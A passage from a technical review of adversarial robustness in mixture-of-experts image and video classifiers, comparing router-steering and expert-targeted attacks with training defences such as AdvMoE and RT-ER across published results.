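Puigcerver and colleagues then tested ordinary mixtures with hard routing. They used vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and pass each patch, called a token, through a series of layers. Their smaller dense model, ViT-B/32, has 12 layers. The mixture, V-MoE-B/32, is the same except that every second layer has up to 32 experts in place of one component, and a router picks two of them for each token. They also trained a larger dense model, ViT-B++/32, to match the mixture's accuracy on clean images.

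All the models were trained first on JFT-300M, a private dataset in which an image can have several correct labels, and then on ImageNet. The table gives their size, computation per image and error rates on clean images. For JFT-300M, the error rate is the share of images for which the model's top label was not one of the correct ones.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | GFLOPs per image | JFT-300M error | ImageNet error |
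|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller dense model | 102.1 | 8.9 | 60.7% | 19.3% |
| Larger dense model | 193.6 | 17.9 | 57.1% | 17.2% |
| Mixture, 2 experts | 130.5 | 12.1 | 59.5% | 18.9% |
| Mixture, 4 experts | 187.1 | 12.2 | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Mixture, 8 experts | 300.5 | 12.2 | 57.3% | 18.0% |
| Mixture, 16 experts | 527.2 | 12.3 | 56.4% | 17.8% |
| Mixture, 32 experts | 980.6 | 12.4 | 56.5% | 17.8% |

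The paper describes the mixtures as more robust than dense models that use the same amount of computation, but neither dense model is an exact match. The 32-expert mixture used 12.4 GFLOPs (billion arithmetic operations) per image, about 39% more than the smaller dense model and 31% less than the larger one. A mixture with two experts already used nearly all of the extra computation relative to the smaller model, so the increase comes mainly from running two experts per token.

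The attack was PGD with 40 steps and a range of ℓ∞ budgets. Over much of that range, the 32-expert mixture made fewer errors than the smaller dense model on both datasets. The larger dense model did about as well as the mixture.

This result supports mixtures as an efficient design, because the mixture matched the larger dense model's robustness with much less computation. It is weaker evidence that extra parameters make a model robust. The mixture had five times as many parameters as the larger dense model, which by Bubeck and Sellke's formula lowers its minimum possible sensitivity by a factor of about 2.3, yet the two were about equally robust. The mixture was also 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the smaller dense model on clean ImageNet images, and the two models' errors followed the same trend as the budget grew, so some of the mixture's advantage under attack may come from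 better general accuracy.

None of these models was robust in absolute terms. With a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 255-step pixel scale, the smaller dense model's error on JFT-300M rose from 60.7% to 74.4%.

Puigcerver and colleagues also adversarially trained the smaller dense model and the mixture on ImageNet, using ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. Error on clean images rose to 51.7% for the dense model and 49.8% for the mixture, and the mixture again did better under attack over a wide range of budgets. They did not report the same training for the larger dense model, so this test can't separate the effect of splitting from that of 39% more computation. They gave no error bars, though they described their robustness figures as fairly stable across settings.

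Adding experts helped less than the theory might suggest. On JFT-300M, robustness improved up to 16 experts and was almost the same with 32. After training on ImageNet, all mixtures with more than two experts were about equally robust. In the ideal linear case, going from four experts to 32 could cut sensitivity by a further factor of 2.8, but no such gain appeared.

Each step of the 40-step attack was one fortieth of the budget, so a pixel could reach the limit only if all 40 steps moved it the same way. To address this weakness, Puigcerver and colleagues repeated the test with 100 steps of AutoPGD, the self-adjusting PGD used in AutoAttack. AutoPGD was slightly stronger. It raised the smaller dense model's error at a budget of 0.001 from 74.4% to 75.7%, but the ranking of the models didn't change. A poor choice of step size is therefore less likely to have produced the result. But AutoPGD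 still relies on gradients, so it can miss the jumps in hard routing.

### Are the experts interchangeable?

The attacks often changed which experts the router picked. For each token, Puigcerver and colleagues compared the two experts selected before the attack with the two selected after it. They divided the number of experts in both sets by the number in either, then subtracted the result from one. A token scores 2/3 if one of its two experts was replaced and 1 if both were. In the first expert layer, the average score reached about 0.2 under PGD and 0.5 under AutoPGD. An average of 0.5 means between half and three-quarters of the tokens had at least one expert replaced. Adversarial training generally lowered these scores.

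The mixture kept its advantage over the smaller dense model despite all this switching. Puigcerver and colleagues inferred that two experts give similar outputs for inputs near the boundary between them, which is one of the conditions for a small router term. They added that experts must differ away from the boundaries, because otherwise the mixture would have been no more accurate than a dense model.

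If they are right, specialisation may contribute little to the mixture's robustness. Switching between experts would be harmless because they have learned much the same thing, and the lack of any gain on ImageNet beyond four experts is consistent with this. However, agreement at a boundary doesn't prove that experts are redundant. In the two-input example, the experts (1, 0) and (0, 1) have nothing in common, yet they give identical outputs wherever the two coordinates are equal.

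Switching might also do little harm for other reasons. Only half of the layers contain experts, and these layers add their results to a running total that the rest of the network also feeds, so replacing one expert changes only part of the total. The attack aimed to raise the classification error and changed the routing only as a by-product. The test therefore shows that typical switches are fairly harmless, but an attack aimed at the router could search for the most harmful ones.

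Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how interchangeable experts are, though in language models and on ordinary text rather than attacks. In *HDA-MoE*, they took four mixtures and replaced one selected expert at a time with one that the router had ranked just too low to select. When they replaced any expert but the top-ranked one, the layer's new output had an average cosine similarity of 0.949 with the original, where 1 means the same direction. Replacing the top-ranked expert changed the output more. Part of the similarity probably comes from the weights, since lower-ranked experts contribute less to the output.

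Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, found that experts overlap heavily but are not generally interchangeable. They studied three layers in each of six language models, and compared the experts the router chose for a token with another set that handled a similar share of the tokens. The chosen experts fitted the token better in all 18 layers, and the part of the token's representation left unexplained was typically 28% larger for the alternative set. This is compatible with the inference of Puigcerver and colleagues, because the router was not necessarily close to choosing the alternative experts.

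The share of tokens each expert handles doesn't show how stable the routing is. *FaceMoE* (2026) reports that three experts in a face-recognition system each handled about a third of the tokens under several attacks, and cites this as evidence that small perturbations don't affect the router. But those shares would stay the same even if every token moved to a different expert, as long as the moves balanced out.

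### Expert layers in ResNets

*Robust Experts* tested the idea on smaller networks and found a benefit mainly after adversarial training. It used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which process images in blocks and add each block's output to its input, and trained them on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In the mixtures, a router and several experts replaced one or more blocks or single layers in the later part of the network. The baseline was the same ResNet trained in the same way without expert layers, so it had fewer parameters than the mixtures and used less computation when their router selected more than one expert.

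With normal training, the mixtures were little or no more robust than the baseline. After adversarial training with seven-step PGD, they were more accurate than the baseline under both 20-step PGD and AutoPGD, and about as accurate or slightly more so on clean images. Selecting two experts per input worked better than selecting one. Robustness improved up to about eight experts and then declined, possibly because each expert had too few inputs to learn from. On ImageNet, too, adding experts did not keep making the system less sensitive.

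Some of the mixtures suffered from routing collapse, in which the router sends most inputs to a few experts. An expert that happens to score higher early in training receives more examples, improves faster and is chosen even more often. Designers usually add a balancing loss to the training objective to prevent this. One common version, the switch loss, failed to stop the collapse, while another based on entropy spread the inputs more evenly. The full mixtures also tended to be more robust with the entropy version.

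The most surprising result was that some single experts were more robust than the full mixture when the router was turned off and every input went through the same expert. This happened in adversarially trained mixtures with the switch loss. In the systems with 4 and 16 experts, the best single experts kept about 25% accuracy under PGD, and the best were up to 7.5 percentage points above the baseline. On clean images, the full mixture was still more accurate than any single expert.

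A network with one fixed expert is essentially an ordinary ResNet, so its extra robustness can't come from routing at inference. *Robust Experts* suggests that the collapse concentrated adversarial training on a few experts and made them unusually robust. If so, the mixture helped train a good dense network, but the router then lost some of the benefit by sending inputs to weaker experts.

There are two reasons to be careful with the 25% figure. Picking the best of up to 32 experts after testing them all tends to overstate how well that expert performs. The paper also doesn't specify whether the attack was recomputed for each fixed expert. If the perturbations were computed against the full mixture, the single experts faced only a transfer attack, which is usually weaker.

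### Urban and highway experts

The experts in both studies divided up the work during training. Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner (2024) instead assigned it in advance in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation*. Their networks labelled every pixel of a traffic scene as road, car and so on. One expert learned from 6,132 urban images and the other from 6,132 highway images, and a small router then learned from both sets how to weight their outputs. Their baseline was a single network of the same design as one expert, trained on all the images. They also tested ensembles that combined the same two experts with a fixed rule.

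They tried four kinds of mixture with each of two network designs. Accuracy is the average overlap between the predicted and true regions for each class, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.05, or nearly 13/255. The table shows some results for one design, DeepLabv3+, including the mixture that did best under PGD. In the last column, the attacker used the same perturbation on every image.

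| Model | No attack | One-step attack | PGD | Same perturbation for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, all data | 39.4 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Urban expert | 42.5 | 7.9 | 1.1 | 4.7 |
| Highway expert | 20.5 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average of the two experts | 34.2 | 7.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Best mixture under PGD | 44.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 |

The mixture had the highest accuracy without an attack and clearly did best under the one-step attack. It also came first under PGD, but its score of 2.8 out of 100 was too low to be usable. With the other network design, FRRN, the best mixture scored 0.75 under PGD and the single network 0.35. The mixtures were also roughly twice the size of the single network, so ensembles of the same two experts are a fairer comparison. The best mixture still had a small lead over those ensembles.

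Pavlitska and colleagues often compare models by the percentage of accuracy they lose, which can be misleading. By that measure, the highway expert was the most robust model in the table under the one-step attack, losing 67% of its accuracy while the single network lost 79%. But the highway expert started with much lower accuracy because it performed poorly on urban scenes, and it still ended with the lowest score.

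They conclude that mixtures are in most cases more robust, including to an attack that uses one perturbation for every image. But under that attack, all eight mixtures scored lower than the single network of the same design, and the results against the ensembles were mixed. Such a perturbation is convenient for an attacker because it can be reused without further computation.

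## The case that splitting moves the weakness to the router and the weakest expert

With hard routing, an attacker can cause an error either by fooling the expert the router picked or by making the router pick an expert that answers wrongly. A dense model has no router, so the attacker can only fool the model itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, called this a "two-way attack mode" and suggested that it could make the attacker's job easier. On this view, splitting a classifier moves its weakness to the router and the weakest expert the attacker can reach.

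### The reachable-expert condition

Take a mixture with top-1 routing, and let k(x) be the expert the router scores highest on input x. The mixture's answer is

F(x) = fₖ₍ₓ₎(x)

The attacker may replace the input x with any x′ within the budget. An expert is reachable from x if the router picks it for at least one such x′. The input x is safe only if every reachable expert answers correctly at every x′ for which the router picks it. An expert's errors elsewhere within the budget do no harm, because the router never sends it those inputs.

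Suppose each expert, tested alone, withstands attack on 60% of inputs. If no perturbation within the budget can change the routing, the mixture also withstands attack on 60%. If the attacker can instead reach two experts from every input, and their failures are independent, both experts withstand attack on only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of inputs. On the other 64%, the attacker can fool at least one expert, which is enough to evade the mixture. With four reachable experts, the 36% drops to about 13%.

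These figures depend heavily on assuming that the experts fail independently. If both experts fail on the same inputs, the mixture keeps 60%, but if their failures overlap as little as possible, it may keep only 20%. Specialists may also be much weaker outside their own area. An expert might withstand attack on 60% of the inputs it normally receives but on only 10% of those that normally go to other experts, which are the ones an attacker would send it.

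The 36% is also a floor, because it assumes that whenever an expert has a weak point within the budget, the router picks that expert there. In practice, one perturbation has to both steer the router and fool the expert it picks, within the same budget. A perturbation that would fool one expert can even fail because it also sends the input to another expert that classifies it correctly. The argument is most worrying when the attacker has white-box access and can search for perturbations that do both. It gets more complicated when several layers have their own routers, because the attacker can then steer an input along different paths, of which three layers with four experts each give 64.

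A cascade can fail in this way without a learned router. In the cascades of *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, the first model that can certify its answer decides the output. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that the cascade as a whole can still change its answer within the budget. Suppose the first model answers "8" for an image of a 3 but can't certify that answer, and the second model certifies "3". A small perturbation may let the first model certify "8", which changes the cascade's answer from "3" to "8". Both certificates are valid, because each guarantees only that its own model's answer won't change.

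Mangal and colleagues built an attack that looks for such switches. It cut the accuracy of one MNIST cascade from a claimed certified 96.3% to 11.2%, while the best single model in that cascade had a certified accuracy of 95.5%. They write that the cascades' accuracy under attack was almost always lower than their best member's certified accuracy, but their results show this in only 7 of 15 tests, all on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the cascades stayed one to seven points above their best member, although a stronger attack might lower those figures.

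### Why voting is different

Fooling one expert is usually not enough to change a vote. If three experts each withstand attack on 60% of inputs, again with independent failures, at least two of them withstand attack on 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8% of inputs. A majority vote therefore withstands attack on at least 64.8% of inputs, while hard routing among the same experts could withstand attack on as few as 0.6³ = 21.6%.

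Voting can also preserve certificates. Mangal and colleagues certify a vote only if the certified votes for the winner outnumber all the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any other class. The benefit depends on how the models overlap. In their example, three models each cover 50 of 100 inputs, meaning they are correct and certified on them. If two of the three cover each of 75 inputs, the vote is certified on 75%. If all three cover the same 25 inputs and each covers another 25 alone, the vote is certified on only 25%. Mangal and colleagues found it hard to get an improvement from voting on realistic datasets.

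The 64.8% counts an input as lost whenever two experts can each be fooled, even if each needs a different perturbation. An attacker has to fool both with the same perturbation, so a majority vote could do better than this. In practice, though, one perturbation often fools both, because models trained on the same data tend to rely on similar features. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, cite work showing that perturbations transfer poorly only when the models are smooth and their gradients point in different directions. They add that adaptive attacks broke several early ensembles whose members were trained to differ.

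Even voters with nothing in common may add little protection. Suppose two linear classifiers have gradients at right angles, and fooling either one takes a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 1. Adding the two perturbations fools both, and the result has a size of only √2, about 1.41. Under an ℓ∞ budget, fooling both may take no larger a perturbation than fooling one, because if the classifiers use different pixels, the attacker can change each set by the full budget. In the attack by He and colleagues on class specialists, a single perturbation made every specialist that could output the target class vote for it.

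Another option is to pick the expert at random, so that the attacker can't influence the choice. Accuracy under attack then can't fall below the experts' average robust accuracy, which would be 60% in the two-expert example. But random selection doesn't strengthen the experts. Dbouk and Shanbhag attacked randomised pairs of adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, using an attack designed for random selection. For all five network designs tested, the pair was less robust than one ordinary adversarially trained network. Since random selection can't bring accuracy under attack below the members' average, the members were probably less robust to begin with.

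### Attacks on one part at a time

Zhang and colleagues measured how vulnerable each part of a mixture is. They trained mixtures of four experts and a single-layer top-1 router on clean images only. The experts were ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and small vision transformers for TinyImageNet, with a budget of 2/255.

To aim a perturbation δ at the router, they computed it against a version of the mixture in which only the router received the perturbed image:

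Σᵢ aᵢ(x + δ) fᵢ(x)

To aim it at the experts, they kept the routing weights from the clean image and perturbed only what the experts received:

Σᵢ aᵢ(x) fᵢ(x + δ)

They then gave the perturbed image to the whole mixture, so both parts received it regardless of which one the attack had targeted. The table shows the resulting accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and attack | No attack | Aimed at the router | Aimed at the experts |
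|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 92.14 | 54.67 | 3.11 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 92.14 | 55.20 | 2.95 |
| TinyImageNet, PGD | 82.05 | 59.00 | 29.21 |
| TinyImageNet, AutoAttack | 82.05 | 58.95 | 26.11 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the experts are much more vulnerable than the router, and attributed this to the experts' greater complexity. The experts were easy to fool, but so is almost any network without adversarial training. The test had no dense baseline, so it can't show whether splitting contributed to their vulnerability.

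The figures for the router are harder to interpret. While computing these perturbations, the attack assumed that the experts still saw the clean image. If all four experts classify that image correctly, changing the routing can't make the answer wrong in this calculation, so the attack has little to work with. The reachable-expert argument is mainly about experts that are right on the clean image and wrong on the perturbed one, and this attack doesn't search for them. Nor do the figures show how much of the lost accuracy came from changes in routing, since the experts also received the perturbed image in the final test. (PGD against the whole CIFAR-10 mixture left 52.5% accuracy, far above the 3.1% for the expert-aimed version, so it clearly missed many perturbations that work.)

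Zhang and colleagues repeated the PGD tests after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the mixture had 79.1% accuracy on clean images, 78.9% when the attack targeted the router and 73.9% when it targeted the experts. Attacking the whole mixture reduced accuracy to 53.7%, a much larger drop than either separate attack caused. On TinyImageNet, accuracy was 83.8% when the attack targeted the router, above the 70.8% on clean images. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so an attack that raises accuracy is not a useful test of the router.

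The adversarial training was unstable. Between epochs 80 and 90 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by more than 20 points on clean images and more than 10 under attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the router switching to different experts on perturbed images. Standard adversarial training improves the mixture's overall output, so it can leave some experts weak, and this may not show until the router starts using them.

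They also derived a formula for how far an attacker can perturb an input before the answer might change:

ε = margin / Σᵢ ( rᵢMᵢ + aᵢ(x)Lᵢ )

The margin is the correct class's lead, rᵢ is the router's sensitivity for expert i, Mᵢ is the largest score that expert can give the correct class, and Lᵢ is the expert's Lipschitz constant. Leaving the router's contribution aside, suppose two experts have weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If both have a Lipschitz constant of 1, they contribute 1 to the sum. If the second has a constant of 10, they contribute 1.9, so an expert with a tenth of the weight can nearly halve the guaranteed distance. The formula is somewhat optimistic because it includes the fall in the correct class's score but not the possible rise in another's. It also requires smooth routing, so it doesn't cover the top-1 routers in these experiments.

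### Attacks on both parts together

In *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran attacks that combined the two routes to an error. They used UCF-101, a set of video clips showing 101 kinds of human action. Their mixture had four complete video networks as experts and a small top-1 router, and was trained with ordinary adversarial training. It classified about 50% of clean clips correctly. The table shows its accuracy under attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

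| What the attack tried to do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change the router's output, with PGD | 42.20% |
| Move the router away from its original choice, with a stronger attack | 23.52% |
| Do the same and steer it to the expert it had scored lowest | 18.13% |
| Make the experts answer wrongly, with PGD | 31.98% |
| Make the experts answer wrongly, with a stronger attack | 28.11% |
| Make the whole mixture answer wrongly, with PGD | 22.09% |
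| Make the whole mixture answer wrongly, with a stronger attack | 15.05% |
| Make the whole mixture answer wrongly and move the router | 7.03% |
| Make the whole mixture answer wrongly and steer the router to its lowest-scored expert | 4.95% |

After the last attack, the mixture correctly classified only about a tenth of the clips it normally gets right. Wang and colleagues steered the router to the expert with the lowest score, guessing it would be the weakest. This choice seems to have helped only modestly. It lowered accuracy by 5.4 points more than just moving the router did in the router attack, and by 2.1 points more in the joint attack. Adding any goal for the router to the strong attack on the whole mixture had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 15.05% to 7.03%.

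In principle, an attack on the whole mixture could find every perturbation that the joint attack finds, because each one makes the mixture misclassify the input. The whole-mixture attack probably missed many of them because gradients don't capture the jumps in hard routing, so an attack needs a separate objective for the router.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues adversarially trained a dense model. It was 54.5% accurate on clean clips, 24.8% under PGD and 23.3% under AutoAttack. It has no router, so they couldn't run the joint attack on it. In the same comparisons, the mixture was 19.2% accurate under PGD and 6.2% under the joint attack, slightly different from the results in the table. The mixture was somewhat weaker than the dense model under PGD, and much weaker when the attack also targeted its router.

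Two things make the comparison less clear-cut. First, the dense model used 4.79 GFLOPs per clip and the mixture only 1.83. This difference in compute probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since a sparser single network that used 2.53 GFLOPs still kept 23.9% accuracy under PGD. Second, Wang and colleagues don't report their stronger whole-model attack for the dense model, although that attack doesn't need a router. It lowered the mixture's accuracy by about seven points more than PGD did. A similar loss would leave the dense model at about 18%, still nearly three times the mixture's 6.2% under the joint attack.

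Chen and colleagues found a similar disadvantage on CIFAR-10. After ordinary adversarial training, their mixture was less robust against PGD attacks than a dense network the size of a single path through the mixture. The mixture had far more parameters in total, so a lack of capacity can't be the reason. A training method designed for mixtures later removed this disadvantage.

### A weak expert that standard tests miss

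Zhang and Wang test the weakest-expert argument most directly, using a mixture of experts suited to different perturbation norms. They chose these experts from a range of candidate networks and varied how specialised an expert could be. A candidate's worst robust accuracy across the three norms had to be within 2 percentage points of the best candidate's under the strict setting, and within 10 points under the loose one.

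They first tested the mixtures with AutoAttack. They then ran an attack with an ℓ∞ budget that steered inputs to the expert specialised in ℓ1 perturbations and tried to make it misclassify them. This expert is a natural target because its specialisation leaves it less protected against ℓ∞ changes.

| Dataset and setting | AutoAttack (ℓ∞) | Attack steering to the ℓ1 expert |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, strict | 19.71% | 14.58% |
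| CIFAR-100, loose | 22.29% | 9.74% |
| ImageNet-100, strict | 41.96% | 38.18% |
| ImageNet-100, loose | 47.53% | 15.67% |

More specialised experts made the mixture look more robust under AutoAttack and much less robust under the steering attack. On ImageNet-100, relying on AutoAttack alone would have meant choosing the loose setting, which gained 5.6 points on that test but left the mixture with less than half the accuracy under the steering attack. Even under the strict setting, AutoAttack overestimated robustness by at least 3.8 points on ImageNet-100 and 5.1 on CIFAR-100.

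### Which part is weaker?

Zhang and colleagues found the experts weaker than the router. Wang and colleagues found the same when they used plain PGD on each part, with accuracy of 32.0% when they attacked the experts and 42.2% when they attacked the router. Their strongest attacks reversed the order, lowering the router figure by another 24 points, to 18.1%, and the expert figure by only 4, to 28.1%.

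The attacks on the router also had different aims. Wang and colleagues tried to change the router's choice directly, whereas Zhang and colleagues tried to make the final answer wrong while assuming clean inputs to the experts. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison also used undefended experts, which fail under almost any competent attack, while Wang and colleagues had already adversarially trained theirs. Changing the routing becomes a relatively more useful way to cause an error when the experts are stronger.

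An experiment by Chen and colleagues fits this explanation. They adversarially trained only the routers of a CIFAR-10 mixture. Under 50-step PGD, every routing choice stayed the same on 76.3% of the test images, but only 31.7% of the test images both kept their routing and were classified correctly. Adversarially training the experts as well improved overall robustness but made the routing less stable. So which part is weaker can depend on which one the designer has hardened, and hardening one part may partly undo the protection of the other.

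### When a change of expert does no harm

Defenders of mixtures can reply that changing the routing need not change the answer. The reachable-expert condition allows for this, since an attacker gains nothing by switching an image between two experts that are both right. Chen and colleagues' mixture with hardened routers was 37.6% accurate overall under attack, so it must have classified roughly 6% of images correctly even though the routing had changed.

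Puigcerver and colleagues base this reply on their vision transformers, which kept their advantage over the smaller dense model even when attacks changed many of the routing choices. Each expert can process only a limited number of tokens and may ignore the excess, so an attacker might do damage by overloading one. They added this goal to their attack, but it did not help significantly. However, they did not test a different attack, which is to steer an input to the expert most likely to get it wrong.

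The design of the mixture probably matters as well. An expert in Wang and colleagues' mixture is a complete network, so switching experts replaces nearly the whole calculation. Switching might do less harm in Puigcerver and colleagues' networks, where an expert is only one component of a layer. Sharing most of the network doesn't guarantee robustness, though, since the steering attack still worked on Zhang and Wang's mixtures, which had separate experts in only three layers. Those experts had been chosen for different strengths, which made some of them poor substitutes for others. More similar experts would make switching safer, but Puigcerver and colleagues point out that experts which all learn similar functions waste capacity.

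## The case for making every reachable expert robust

An attacker can exploit the router only if some reachable expert gets the input wrong. Training can address this by making the router keep its choice when the input changes slightly, so that fewer experts are reachable, or by making experts robust on inputs they don't normally receive. On this view, whether splitting helps depends on how the designer trains the router and experts.

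Several training methods introduced since 2022 are designed to do one or both. Most of their evidence compares mixtures trained the new way with mixtures trained the old way. That can show that the training works, but showing that a split classifier beats a global one requires a comparison with a dense model trained equally well.

### Training the router and the experts in turn

AdvMoE, the training method from *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), came out of that paper's finding that hardening the experts makes the routing less stable. It treats the two parts as linked problems. Let ψ be the experts' parameters, φ the routers' parameters and L the training loss. The method looks for

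min over ψ of L(ψ, φ\*(ψ)), where φ\*(ψ) is the φ that minimises L(ψ, φ)

AdvMoE chooses the experts on the assumption that the routers will adapt to them. The loss L, called TRADES, is the ordinary loss on clean images plus a penalty on how far a perturbation can move the model's output probabilities. Solving the problem exactly would be too slow, so AdvMoE alternates between updating the routers on one batch of images with the experts fixed and updating the experts on another batch with the routers fixed. Each update uses fresh perturbations computed against the current mixture. The whole procedure takes about twice the computation of ordinary adversarial training.

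In the main tests, each layer had two experts, and each expert used half of the layer's channels (the feature maps that a layer computes). The dense baseline used all the channels for every image and was also trained with TRADES. The table shows robust accuracy in percent at 8/255. WRN-28-10 is a wider network than ResNet-18.

| Network and dataset | Dense, PGD | AdvMoE, PGD | Dense, AutoAttack | AdvMoE, AutoAttack |
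|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50.13 | 51.83 | 44.72 | 45.13 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 51.75 | 55.73 | 45.13 | 45.89 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 27.23 | 28.05 | 23.11 | 23.33 |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 27.90 | 28.82 | 23.45 | 23.57 |

The gains of 0.8 to 4.0 points under PGD shrink to between 0.1 and 0.8 points under AutoAttack. AdvMoE beat the dense network under PGD in nine of the twelve combinations of network and dataset and lost in the other three, including ResNet-18 on ImageNet (43.3% against 44.6%).

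The result looks better at equal computation. The ResNet-18 mixture needed 0.15 GFLOPs per image, and a smaller dense network that needed 0.14 kept 42.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, 2.9 points less than the mixture. The full dense network needed 0.54 GFLOPs, so AdvMoE gave roughly the same robustness for less than a third of the computation at inference. However, neither PGD nor AutoAttack includes a separate objective for the router, and attacks with such an objective did much more damage to the video mixtures of Wang and colleagues.

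Wang and colleagues designed their own training method around those attacks. Each epoch has three steps:

1. They attack the router and train it to keep the expert it chose for the clean clip.
2. They steer the router towards its lowest-scored expert, take the two experts it now ranks highest, and train those two on perturbations computed against each of them.
3. They attack the whole mixture and train all of it.

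Each step also penalises sensitivity, measured as the squared change in output divided by the squared change in input. The table shows accuracy in percent on UCF-101 at 8/255. The third row shows a mixture trained with only the third step.

| Model and training | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ordinary adversarial training | 54.51 | 24.84 | 23.30 | – |
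| Mixture, ordinary adversarial training | 49.23 | 19.23 | 21.43 | 6.15 |
| Mixture, third step only | 51.65 | 30.22 | 22.64 | 9.78 |
| Mixture, all three steps | 54.29 | 36.37 | 34.29 | 33.96 |

The joint attack, which steers the router while pushing the classifier toward a wrong answer, had been by far the most damaging. After all three steps, it was barely stronger than AutoAttack. Training the whole mixture with the new loss hardly helped against it, so the separate work on the router and the experts seems to have been essential. An attack on the router alone left 51.9% accuracy, close to the accuracy on clean clips.

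The comparison with the dense model is less fair. The dense model had only ordinary adversarial training, without the sensitivity penalty or the stronger training attack, and it had one round per epoch while the mixture had three. The third row shows that the new loss alone added 11.0 points to the mixture under PGD and 1.2 under AutoAttack. As a rough estimate, the same gains would bring the dense model to about 36% under PGD, level with the full method, but only about 24.5% under AutoAttack, ten points below it.

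An ablation gives some further support to the three-step schedule. With conventional PGD as the training attack, the mixture kept roughly 28% accuracy under PGD at 10/255, compared with 33.6% for the full method and 22.0% for the dense model. The schedule may well help in its own right, but a dense model trained with the same loss and amount of computation could still close much of the gap. At inference, the mixture needs less than half the dense model's computation per clip.

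### Strengthening the next expert in line

If a perturbation changes the routing, the input will often go to the expert that the router had ranked second. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty for that expert to ordinary adversarial training. Their method, RT-ER, minimises

max over δ of CE(F(x + δ), y) + β · KL(f₂(x + δ), f₂(x))

CE is the usual classification loss of the whole mixture F on the perturbed image, and f₂ is the second-ranked expert. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far that expert's output probabilities on the perturbed image are from those on the clean one. The constant β sets the penalty's strength.

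The penalty rewards consistency even when an expert is wrong, so an expert that gave the same output for every image would satisfy it perfectly. Something like this seems to have happened at β = 9, where accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing. Zhang and colleagues explain that at this setting the penalty dominated training from the start, when the experts' outputs were still meaningless. Raising β from 1 to 6 reduced clean accuracy from 81.7% to 77.8% but increased accuracy under PGD from 64.1% to 69.1%.

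The table compares RT-ER with three other ways of training the same CIFAR-10 mixture of four ResNet-18 experts at 8/255.

| Training | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 79.08% | 53.74% | – |
| TRADES | 83.81% | 52.54% | 38.90% |
| AdvMoE | 76.83% | 58.67% | 44.17% |
| RT-ER | 77.81% | 69.09% | 54.36% |

The headline gain is the 15 points between 53.74% and 69.09%. There is no AutoAttack figure for ordinary adversarial training, so the gain has no direct check. AutoAttack did lower the other three methods by similar amounts, and RT-ER kept a lead of about ten points over AdvMoE. (The clean accuracy listed with RT-ER's AutoAttack result is 75.92%, so that figure may come from a different training run.)

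PGD was a poor test of these mixtures because it left the undefended mixture almost as accurate as the adversarially trained one, while AutoAttack cut the undefended mixture's accuracy to 14.3%. To rule out the jumps in hard routing as the explanation, Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on a smooth version of the mixture that averages all the experts. RT-ER kept 69.0% accuracy, but the undefended mixture kept 46.0%, so this attack also missed many perturbations that work.

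On TinyImageNet the gain was smaller, with accuracy under PGD rising from 50.9% to 56.8%. Perturbations aimed only at the experts reduced accuracy to 46.3%, lower than the attack on the whole mixture did. Zhang and colleagues propose judging a single mixture by its lowest accuracy across attacks, and by that rule RT-ER's gain on TinyImageNet is 4.2 points.

RT-ER may be the best of the four ways to train this mixture, but all the baselines in these tests are mixtures, so the tests can't show whether it would beat a dense network. Zhang and colleagues describe the extra computation in training as minimal, since each example involves only one additional expert, but they don't give training times.

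### Buying back clean accuracy

RT-ER's mixture was 14 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than a mixture with ordinary training. To recover some of this, Zhang and colleagues combine the two in a dual model:

F_D(x) = (1 − α) · F_S(x) + α · F_R(x)

The dual model gives the robust mixture a weight α of at least 0.5 and the standard mixture the remaining 1 − α. Even if an attacker makes the standard mixture put all its probability on a wrong class, the dual model still answers correctly if the robust mixture's probability for the right class exceeds its probability for every other class by more than (1 − α)/α. This threshold is 0.43 at α = 0.7 and 0.11 at α = 0.9. A higher α therefore protects more inputs but gives the more accurate standard mixture less influence. With two separately trained mixtures, raising α from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered clean accuracy from 89.8% to 83.3% and raised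 accuracy under PGD from 67.8% to 70.7%.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the two mixtures together, alternating between RT-ER on the robust mixture and ordinary training of the combined output on clean images. This should widen the robust mixture's lead. At α = 0.7, the trade-off seems to have almost disappeared. On CIFAR-10, the jointly trained model had 92.3% clean accuracy, slightly above the standard mixture's 92.1%, and kept 74.6% accuracy under PGD and 54.6% under AutoAttack.

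In the same tests, however, the jointly trained dual model's accuracy fell to 45.6% when AutoAttack targeted only its standard mixture. This attack was more effective than the one on the whole model, which must therefore have missed perturbations that work. The true robust accuracy can't be higher than 45.6%. On TinyImageNet, accuracy was 52.9% when AutoAttack targeted the whole model and 28.8% when it targeted only the standard mixture.

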